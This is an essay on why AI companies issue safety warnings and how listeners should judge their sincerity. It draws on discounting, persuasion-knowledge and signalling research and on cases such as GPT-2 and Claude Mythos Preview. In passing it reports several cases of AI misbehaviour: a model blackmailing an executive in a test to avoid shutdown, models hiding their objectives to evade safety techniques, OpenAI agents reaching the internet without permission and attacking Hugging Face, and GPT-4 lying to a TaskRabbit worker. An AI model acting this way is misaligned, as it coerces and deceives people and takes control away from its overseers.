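# How AI companies' safety messages respond to criticism of their motives

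## What AI companies say about danger, and what they are accused of

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The chief executives of all three have signed a public warning that AI could cause human extinction, and all three companies present themselves as careful enough to build AI. Observers disagree sharply about why the companies talk this way. The disagreement matters because legislators, customers and investors must decide how much weight to give a seller's warning about its own product.

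A safety message is any public statement by a frontier AI company about the dangers of AI or about its own precautions. Some safety messages are warnings that the technology is dangerous, and others are assurances that the company handles it responsibly. Sam Altman issued a warning in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, when he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Casey Newton cited the line in *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, an April 2026 column in Platformer. Anthropic offers an assurance on the page where it introduces itself to investors, which describes it as a company "dedicated to securing [AI's] benefits and mitigating its risks".

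AI companies usually pair warnings about danger with assurances about safety, and each supports the other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a responsible company, with firm safeguards in place, should reach the most powerful AI before more reckless rivals do. That argument depends on the warning, because if AI were harmless, it would hardly matter who got there first. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* argues that talk of danger also has a commercial effect, since it reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely.

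### Where the companies speak

Executives' essays are the most visible channel for AI companies' warnings about danger. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Amodei wrote that "Humanity needs to wake up" and, in a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) picked out as the bleakest, called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization will struggle to restrain it at all. Executives have also given warnings in testimony. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and asked for regulation.

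Other messages about danger concern specific products. OpenAI held GPT-2 back from general release in 2019, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, both citing the danger. With most major models, the companies publish a long report on their test results, including some unflattering findings. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that one of its models had blackmailed an executive over a supposed affair in a test scenario to avoid being shut down. These reports rest on a safety framework, meaning a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic also courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety, and Ortutay (2026) wrote in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways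 the company's main selling point.

These channels differ in how much a company loses by using them dishonestly. A blog post costs almost nothing to publish, whether or not it is true, and economists call such statements cheap talk. Holding back a finished model is a costly signal. It gives up revenue, which a company that did not mean its warning would be reluctant to do, so it is evidence that the warning is sincere.

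The newest channel for these warnings is the prospectus, the document that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside Anthropic share the concern. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they behave "may decline as a result". Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident.

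Anthropic's risk disclosures are more striking for their content than their length, because companies seldom tell prospective shareholders that their product might end the human race. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, against 38 out of more than 250 for Elon Musk's SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta at the time of its own share sale. Length proves little, since the same comparison gives 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing firm whose machines few people consider a threat to humanity. Securities law requires companies to disclose their risks, and omitting one invites lawsuits, so lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of.

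Anthropic also offers many assurances in the same filing, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On the opening pages, it explains that it is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board. On most other matters, the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes. An investor can read these provisions as a restraint on the profit motive or as a way for the founders to keep control, and they are probably both.

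### The extinction statement of 2023

The clearest and shortest example of a company warning is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale dangers from AI, released the statement on 30 May 2023. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by then, including Altman for OpenAI, Demis Hassabis for Google DeepMind and Amodei for Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the work on neural networks that underlies modern AI, also signed. The third, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not. None of Meta's leaders had signed either, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction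 Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the same release.

The organisers deliberately kept the text short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message, which was meant to unite people who shared a general worry but disagreed about the particulars. The center also wanted experts who took the severe risks seriously to see how many others did. Hendrycks described the result as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. The text went first to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and then to the companies, where some employees added their names.

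Roose remarked on the "unusual position" of the executives, who were calling for tighter rules on a technology that many of them were trying to build faster than their competitors. The statement contains no policy, no deadline and no commitment by anyone who signed. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published a letter with a specific request, a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed that letter, but few were from the leading laboratories. No chief executive of a major AI company signed it apart from Musk, who was reportedly preparing a competitor to ChatGPT.

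A sceptic will see the two documents as evidence that the executives were willing to warn of danger only while doing so required no sacrifice. Their defenders can answer that people who agree about a danger often disagree about the remedy, which is why Hendrycks left remedies out. Many signatories were professors with no model to sell, so a sales motive could explain only some of the signatures.

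The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported the statement the same day, along with two doubts about it. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz wondered whether the campaign was connected to the executives' calls for regulation, and recalled that Facebook had once asked for rules and then taken part when legislators wrote them. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the paper, had already argued in March that apocalyptic talk was good marketing for someone in Altman's position.

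### Four accounts of the warnings

Kantrowitz and Merchant were both making motive attributions, which are a listener's inferences about why a speaker says something. Motive attribution matters because it tends to lead to discounting, in which people trust a statement less once they see that the speaker has another reason to make it. Most of what critics and defenders have written about the companies' warnings can be reduced to four views.

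- Warnings advertise the product, because a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity sounds powerful enough to be worth buying or investing in.
- Warnings are meant to shut out competitors, by bringing about regulatory capture: rules bent to serve the firms they govern, here by burdening smaller companies and developers who give their models away.
- Warnings are sincere, and the people who build AI say it is dangerous because they think so.
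- Warnings are contradicted by conduct, since the companies race ahead and lobby against rules while they talk of catastrophe, which makes the talk safety-washing, a way to look more responsible than one's behaviour warrants.

Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, said that OpenAI and Anthropic's talk of a slowdown in June 2026 "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meaning marketing ahead of a company's first sale of shares to the public. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to sideline rivals. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* reports both remarks. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, wrote when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic,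 contrasted Altman's decade of warnings with OpenAI's lobbying against safety legislation in California and the European Union.

These views are compatible, though people arguing about the companies often assume that only one can be right. An executive can believe a warning, notice that it impresses investors and welcome a rule that happens to hurt a competitor. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive quoted by Axios, described the chief executives' gloomy pronouncements as part fundraising, part justification for their companies' existence and "probably a little part ego, too". The complaint about conduct is compatible with the other views because it concerns what the companies do, and a sincere person can act inconsistently. A warning about danger can also be right or wrong whether the speaker is self-interested or honest.

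A company is also many people: researchers who run the tests, lawyers who draft the risk factors, lobbyists who talk to legislators and salespeople with targets to meet. In April 2026 Altman wrote that "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified". That same month OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in a staff memo that Anthropic had built its story on fear, and promised that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time". OpenAI may not have a single view about fear of AI.

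### Why the question sharpened in 2026

The first reason critics question the companies' motives is money. In early June, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork to sell shares to the public. OpenAI announced its filing on 8 June and left the timing of the sale open, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO* (2026). In the same weeks, both companies sharpened their warnings about recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic called it plausible but uncertain, while OpenAI predicted it by March 2028 and regards it as a goal as well as a danger. Critics noticed the coincidence. It is suggestive but weak evidence on its own, because OpenAI had been calling for an international body with power over the pace of AI development since 2023, well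 before any filing.

Anthropic went ahead with its public offering at $83 a share, and trading began on 19 November. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had raised about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

OpenAI has delayed going public. Altman said in a September interview that, with so much going on around safety, this was "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*), which made the delay itself a safety message. But Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, pointed out that the expected date had been 2027 for months, while the explanation changed from the company's readiness to its valuation and then to safety. Stan added that this does not make the safety explanation untrue. In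 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

Meanwhile the public had soured on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, only 26% viewed it positively, and several chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban it by the 2028 election. A criminal complaint alleges that a 20-year-old man attacked Altman's house with a Molotov cocktail in April 2026. Altman responded by asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Newton condemned the attack but found the plea hollow because Altman had spent ten years warning about AI. The public's hostility complicates the idea that fear sells, since a frightening message may win over investors and large business customers but put off the wider public, who vote and buy subscriptions.

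An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own over many steps. In the summer of 2026, agents running inside OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) described the attack as the background to Amodei's September call for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Before the attack, warnings about uncontrolled AI had rested mainly on forecasts and laboratory tests. The attack provided an actual event to compare them with, but a company that issues such warnings was responsible for it.

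The incidents also revealed a commercial interest that the usual accusations overlook. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a serious accident involving any company's frontier model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. A company in that position has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful and to say so publicly, whether or not it hopes they fail.

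## How listeners infer a speaker's motives

A sincere AI company and a calculating one can issue the same warning, so listeners have to infer the motive behind it. Psychologists, marketing researchers and economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with politicians, advertisers and job applicants as the speakers. Psychologists and marketing researchers study what listeners actually conclude about a speaker's motives, while economists work out what a perfectly logical listener should conclude. These conclusions can differ, so even if many people distrust a company, their distrust may not be justified.

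### The discounting principle

*The processes of causal attribution* (Kelley, 1973) describes a discounting principle, under which people give a cause less credit for an event when they can see another cause that would also have produced it.

*When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) uses a wet lawn to illustrate how learning of one possible cause makes people less sure of another. A homeowner with a new automatic sprinkler sees wet grass in the morning and concludes that the sprinkler worked, but becomes less sure after reading that it rained overnight. Both may have happened, but the wet grass is now poor evidence about the sprinkler. Similarly, a listener may take an AI company's warning as evidence of sincere fear, then become less sure on learning that the warning could bring commercial advantage, even though the company may have both motives.

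A listener who notices that a warning gives the company a commercial advantage may return to their earlier opinion of the company. Psychologists call this "explaining away" and generally regard it as rational. The listener may instead end up trusting the company less than before the warning, and researchers disagree about whether that is reasonable.

Khemlani and Oppenheimer review a 1995 analysis by Michael Morris and Richard Larrick of how much discounting is justified. It depends on how common each cause is to begin with, how reliably each produces the effect, whether the causes tend to occur together and how many rival causes there are. The profit motive may not reliably produce warnings about AI. Meta had as much reason to seek profit in 2023 as its rivals did, yet none of its leaders had signed the extinction statement when it came out. Fear and the profit motive may also occur together.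 If the people who fear AI most are the ones who found companies to build it carefully, learning that a founder stands to make money is weak evidence that the founder isn't afraid.

People do not discount as consistently as Kelley's principle implies. In a 1998 review, John McClure argued that researchers had partly created the effect by using a single scale with "person" at one end and "situation" at the other, so that anyone who gave more credit to one cause had to give less to the other. Rehder and Waldmann, in *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, found that people often depart from the logic of explaining away. Shaklee and Fischhoff (1977) proposed that people look for the smallest set of causes that would account for an event and then ignore or dismiss the rest. This tendency weakened when participants were more motivated and the researchers confronted them with their own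 discounting. People arguing over whether a chief executive is afraid or greedy often settle on one motive in this way, because either seems sufficient as an explanation.

### Sincere speakers with a skewed view

In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an experiment that applied Kelley's ideas to persuasion. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the design. Participants read about a town whose main industry threatened to pollute a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned about the lawyer's past ties, which were to either industrial or environmental interests. Some learned about the audience, which was either company workers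 or a mixture of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

When the lawyer had an environmental background, participants thought the speech was sincere but suspected that the background had distorted the lawyer's view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. When the lawyer was speaking to environmentalists, participants suspected the lawyer of telling the audience what it wanted to hear, a reporting bias, and judged the speech insincere. Either suspicion made the speech less persuasive.

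Much of the argument about AI companies deals only with reporting bias, in which speakers say things they do not believe. The former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was answering that charge when he wrote that AI's builders earnestly believe in the danger. His statement does not rule out a knowledge bias. Researchers who entered the field because they feared AI, and who work among others who did the same, could be honest and still overestimate the danger. People who have spent years building a product and hope it succeeds could just as honestly underestimate the danger.

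The experiment also helps explain why statements against interest persuade. A lawyer with industrial ties who argues for protecting the river has no obvious reason to do so except the facts, so listeners attribute the position more to the facts. Kelley called this the augmentation principle. Wood lists nine earlier studies in which speakers who took an unexpected position generally seemed more honest, expert or impartial than speakers who took the expected one, and changed more minds. But few of those studies measured what participants had expected, and the predicted effect did not always appear. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker about whom the audience had no expectations.

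Wood doubted that the effect would extend to claims that listeners find unacceptable. She predicted that such listeners would look for some bias before accepting that the facts had compelled the speaker. If she was right, someone who thinks human extinction by AI is absurd will keep looking for an ulterior motive even when a warning plainly costs the company money. Suspicion may also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951) discuss the "sleeper effect", in which some opinions move further towards a message after a delay than they did at first. One early explanation was that listeners who doubt a speaker's motives discount the message at the time but not later.

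### When listeners recognise a tactic

Consumers learn over the years what sellers want and how they try to get it. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) builds a theory of persuasion around this knowledge. One of its main ideas is the "change of meaning" that occurs when people recognise an action that once seemed innocent as a tactic. From then on, they try to protect themselves against it.

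Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, tested how a question's sponsor changes its effect on behavior. Asking people whether they intend to do something they approve of makes them more likely to do it, even though the question hardly seems like persuasion. The researchers asked marketing students how likely they were to floss their teeth in the next week, and varied the sponsor named below the question. A week later, students who had not received the question reported flossing 6.41 times on average. Those who saw it without a sponsor reported 10.00 times, those who saw the American Dental Association as sponsor reported 8.30, and those who saw a fictitious association of dental-products manufacturers reported 1.75.

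The manufacturers wanted students to floss more, but the students apparently flossed less. A parallel question about fatty foods reduced consumption when it had no sponsor or came from the American Medical Association, but had no significant effect when it came from a fictitious group of fruit growers. The students reported their own behaviour, and the reversal appeared for only one of the two habits, so the experiment is better evidence that a self-interested source weakens a message than that it turns people against the message.

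Good deeds by companies raise similar suspicions. Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006), in *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations*, gave 128 students a description of a fictitious Belgian cigarette maker. A control group read only this description. The other students also read that the company supported either cancer charities, which were related to its business, or environmental ones, and that this news came from either the company's own advertising or an independent monitor. A second experiment, with 124 students, used the oil company Exxon, for which the environment was the related cause. In both experiments, students rated the company from 1 to 7, with higher scores more favourable.

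| What students read | Cigarette maker | Exxon |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of charity | 3.27 | 3.24 |
| Related cause, from company advertising | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| Related cause, from an independent source | 3.45 | 3.12 |
| Unrelated cause, from company advertising | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| Unrelated cause, from an independent source | 4.38 | 5.13 |

Students rated a cigarette maker lower when it advertised its gifts to cancer charities than when it said nothing. In every condition they were nearly certain that the company wanted to improve its image, with average scores above 6.5 out of 7, so they were not objecting to self-interest as such. Their ratings varied with whether they thought the company also cared about the cause. A third experiment found that a company could avoid the harm by spending more on the good deed than on advertising it.

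An AI company that publicises its safety research is in roughly the same position as a cigarette maker that supports a cancer charity, because the cause reminds people of the harm its product can do. The comparison is imperfect because Yoon and colleagues studied companies with bad reputations, and because giving to charity is optional in a way that making one's own product safe is not. But the experiments show that listeners can assume a company has a selfish motive and still believe it means well. Pointing out that an AI company profits from its safety messages therefore doesn't settle whether it means well, which mattered most to the students in these experiments.

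Recognising a persuasion tactic can increase trust as well as reduce it. In four studies reported in *Beyond Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson (2017) found that thinking about a seller's tactic can make people trust the seller more if the tactic is credible. Isaac and Calder (2025) conclude in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* that the field has demonstrated many effects but still needs better theories to explain them. It is therefore hard to predict from this research alone whether the public will trust AI warnings less once it has learned to recognise them as a genre.

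Public-relations researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation discloses its own fault before anyone else does. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen reported in 2005 that an organisation earned higher credibility ratings when it broke the news of its own crisis than when another party revealed it first. Anthropic likewise disclosed that one of its models had resorted to blackmail in a test. Such a disclosure is a statement against interest when it is made, but a company that expects the news to come out anyway has a selfish reason to make it.

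### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists usually begin with a speaker and a listener who reason perfectly and know each other's interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something the listener does not and can say anything about it without penalty. The listener then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the listener can learn only the range in which the truth lies. In general, the more similar their preferences, the more the listener can learn.

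As an example with invented numbers, suppose the danger of AI lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a regulator wants its rules to be as strict as the danger warrants. A company knows the true value but wants rules 0.1 stricter than that, perhaps because strict rules would hurt a rival. The regulator cannot trust an exact figure from the company, because the company would inflate it. If the regulator subtracted something to compensate, the company would inflate the figure further.

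The company can still credibly report the danger as "low" or "high". If each side dislikes rules that are too strict as much as rules that are too lax by the same amount, the boundary between the two reports is one half minus twice the gap in preferences. The gap here is 0.1, so the boundary is 0.3. A regulator who hears "low" sets the rules at 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "high" sets them at 0.65. If the true danger is exactly 0.3, the company wants rules of 0.4, halfway between those two settings, so it is indifferent between the two words. It prefers "low" when the danger is below the boundary and "high" when it is above, so both words are honest. The boundary falls as the gap in preferences widens. Once the gap reaches 0.25, the company would say "high" whatever the true danger, so the regulator learns nothing from the report.

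In this model, the regulator knows which way the company is biased, but observers of AI companies disagree about that. Someone who thinks the companies exaggerate danger to impress investors will adjust the companies' risk estimates down, while someone who thinks they play it down to escape regulation will adjust them up.

Many real statements fall between cheap talk and proof. A prospectus is one example, since false statements in it can lead to lawsuits. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, listeners tend to treat silence as a bad sign because they assume that a company with good results would have published them. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied speakers who can use both cheap talk and messages that are costly to falsify.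 As the cost of lying shrinks, the outcome approaches that of cheap talk.

Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an action can be convincing where words are not. In his model of the job market, employers cannot observe how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. If the degree is worth the effort for able people and not for others, only able people will get one. Employers can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. Applied to companies, the condition under which a signal separates sincere speakers from strategic ones is:

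cost to a sincere company < benefit of being believed < cost to a strategic company

An expensive act is evidence of a company's sincerity only if it would cost an insincere company more. If being believed is worth more than the act costs either company, both will do it, and listeners can't use it to tell them apart. If being believed is worth less than the act costs either of them, neither will do it.

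Holding back a dangerous model can signal that a company is sincere about safety, because a company that cares about the harm it prevents loses less on balance than one that doesn't. The signal is weaker if the company could not have served many customers with the model anyway, or if it is about to sell shares and has an unusual amount to gain from looking responsible. Agreeing to outside audits can also signal sincerity, because a company with something to hide takes a greater risk by letting an auditor in.

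### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives exactly how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere about the dangers of AI and a 50% chance that it is strategic, meaning that it says whatever serves its interests. A sincere company would issue a public warning with probability 0.9. A strategic one would do so with probability 0.6, since warnings have some commercial use. When the company issues a warning, the probability that it is sincere becomes:

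(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%

Now the company does something expensive, such as delaying a profitable product. A sincere company would do this with probability 0.5 and a strategic one with probability 0.1. Starting from 60%, the listener calculates:

(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 88%

The costly act raises the listener's estimate that the company is sincere much more than the warning did, because a strategic company would rarely do it. Even a sincere company would do it only half the time. If the company had the chance to do it and declined, the estimate would fall from 60% to about 45%, which is lower than before the company said anything.

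Repeating the warning should add very little evidence, because a company that has found warnings useful will keep issuing them. Ten essays or interviews would take the listener from 50% to above 98% only if each counted as fresh evidence of the same strength, which would require a strategic company to decide anew each time whether to warn. The 88% figure similarly assumes that a strategic company that has already warned is no more likely than any other strategic company to take the costly step. If it might take that step to make its warnings more believable, 88% is too high.

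### The two meanings of a warning

The figure people would dispute is the 0.6 probability that a strategic company issues a warning. A company that warns about its own product seems to be speaking against its own interest, like a cigarette maker announcing that cigarettes kill. A listener who sees it that way would expect a strategic company to warn rarely, say with probability 0.2. After hearing a warning, that listener should be about 82% confident that the company is sincere.

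But a warning about AI also implies that the product is powerful. An AI model that could break into a bank's computers could probably do a great deal of useful programming, whereas the harm a cigarette does gives smokers no added benefit. A listener who thinks that danger attracts customers would expect a strategic company to warn as readily as a sincere one, with probability 0.9, and should stay at 50%. Both listeners have reasoned correctly from the same warning and disagree only about what a strategic company would do, so repeating the warning will not settle their disagreement.

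An admission is less ambiguous when it reveals a weakness without advertising a strength, as when a company reports that its model invents facts or fails at simple tasks. Such an admission is closer to a true statement against interest. An admission that a model deceived its testers is harder to classify, because it reveals a fault but also suggests that the model has some skill.

A critic can say that an AI company warns of danger to advertise its power and promises safety to calm its customers and regulators. Both charges may be true, since a company can profit from both kinds of message. But the messages cannot confirm the critic's theory that the company is self-serving, because no message would have counted against it.

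Under Bayes' rule, a listener's current confidence in a company must equal the average of their confidence after a warning and after no warning, weighted by how likely each is. In the example, the listener expects a warning with probability 0.75. A warning would raise their confidence from 50% to 60%, and the absence of a warning would lower it to 20%, so the weighted average is 50%. If a warning makes a company look less sincere, then the absence of a warning must make it look more sincere. A critic who would lower their opinion of the company in both cases has made an error. A critic whose opinion would stay the same in both cases is consistent, but has learned nothing from the messages and must have formed that opinion on other grounds. The same applies to admirers who take every warning as a sign of candour and every assurance as a sign of responsibility.

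A theory that a company acts from self-interest can be tested if it predicts which message the company will choose, and when. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's idea of reporting bias suggests one prediction, that a strategic company will vary its message to suit the audience. It might stress danger to legislators considering rules for its rivals, and safety to those considering rules for the company itself. A sincere company also adapts its emphasis to its audience, so the cases that help distinguish the two are those in which a company's estimate of the danger changes while the facts stay the same.

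## The view that warnings advertise the product and hide present harms

Critics who call AI companies' warnings a form of marketing often make two claims. The first is that talk of danger attracts money and customers by making the product look powerful. The second is that talk of distant catastrophe keeps people from noticing the harm AI does now. Either claim could be true without the other. A frightening essay might impress investors without making the public less worried about present harms, or it might distract legislators without attracting customers.

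### Danger as proof of power

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and repeats them as threats. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term to the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg pitches to investors, by which Doctorow means the overblown claim that Meta's technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things. A critic who attacks Meta for controlling minds has accepted that sales pitch and presented it as a danger.

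AI companies make alarming claims about AI themselves. Three weeks after the 2023 extinction statement, Vinsel appeared on an episode of VICE's *CYBER* (2023) titled "Big tech wants you to think AI will kill us all". Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, has since tied the argument to the companies' valuations. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilization. A technology that powerful could presumably also handle routine work, such as answering a customer's email.

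Serazio thinks the alarm helps to sell AI whether or not the people raising it intend that, so proof of their sincerity would not refute his argument. Gary Marcus's phrase "pre-IPO marketing" implies a deliberate tactic. So does "clever marketing trick", which is how an expert at Trinity College described an Anthropic warning, according to Brennan's *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’* (2026). Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a charge that is easier to check when she told the BBC that the warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

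One of the best-known frightening stories about AI is misleading. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a system card, a report on the model's tests and failings. The card describes how GPT-4 hired a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold this on television as evidence that AI can manipulate people.

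Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares the story with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. Researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone. They had given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and they prompted it when it lost track of the task. OpenAI's system card left out the prompts and the help, which made the model look far more independent than it was. GPT-4 did invent the excuse about its eyesight, though. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who rejects the idea that such systems want to survive, told Quanta that a model only playing a role could still do catastrophic damage with access to someone's bank account.

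### GPT-2, a warning that OpenAI took back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold this version, along with its training data and code, and publish only a much smaller one. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam or abuse. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the announcement's seven authors.

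OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2 has some features of an advertisement. It includes a table of record test scores, hand-picked samples of the model's writing, and a closing invitation to apply for jobs. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so any advertising was aimed at recruits and funders. But OpenAI also admitted that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, that a good sample usually took a few tries, and that other researchers could reproduce the model. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

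OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. A version with 345 million parameters came out in May 2019, and the full version followed in November. By then, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible the model's writing was. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full version. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this offered limited reassurance because the public had not yet had access to the version that worried OpenAI most.

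Outside researchers disagreed about the decision at the time. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published on the website of the research group fast.ai a day after the announcement, made a case for release but reached no firm conclusion. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Other developers also withheld large models, though with less publicity. The Allen Institute had held back the large versions of Grover, a similar model it built with the University of Washington, and Hugging Face decided not to release its large GPT-2 model, according to a timeline OpenAI published in August 2019.

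In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but said it had led OpenAI to its strategy of iterative deployment, which means releasing each new model to the public so that society can adjust step by step. Critics can fairly cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. It is weaker evidence of a marketing trick, since OpenAI said it was unsure, and people who are honestly unsure will sometimes be wrong. Altman's concession is also convenient for OpenAI, which now wants to release its models widely.

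### What Anthropic claimed for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a far bolder claim on 7 April 2026, when it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

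Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Many observers suspected that the restriction was a sales technique, and Altman spoke of "fear-based marketing". But the independent developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded "necessary".

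Sceptics wanted to know how often the model was wrong. Security engineers ask for a tool's false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that do not exist, because a tool that reports a thousand flaws is of little use if 900 are imaginary. Anthropic's announcement did not give this rate. Outsiders also could not check most of the findings, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. For many findings, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that outsiders could later use to confirm that the company had not altered its description of the flaw.

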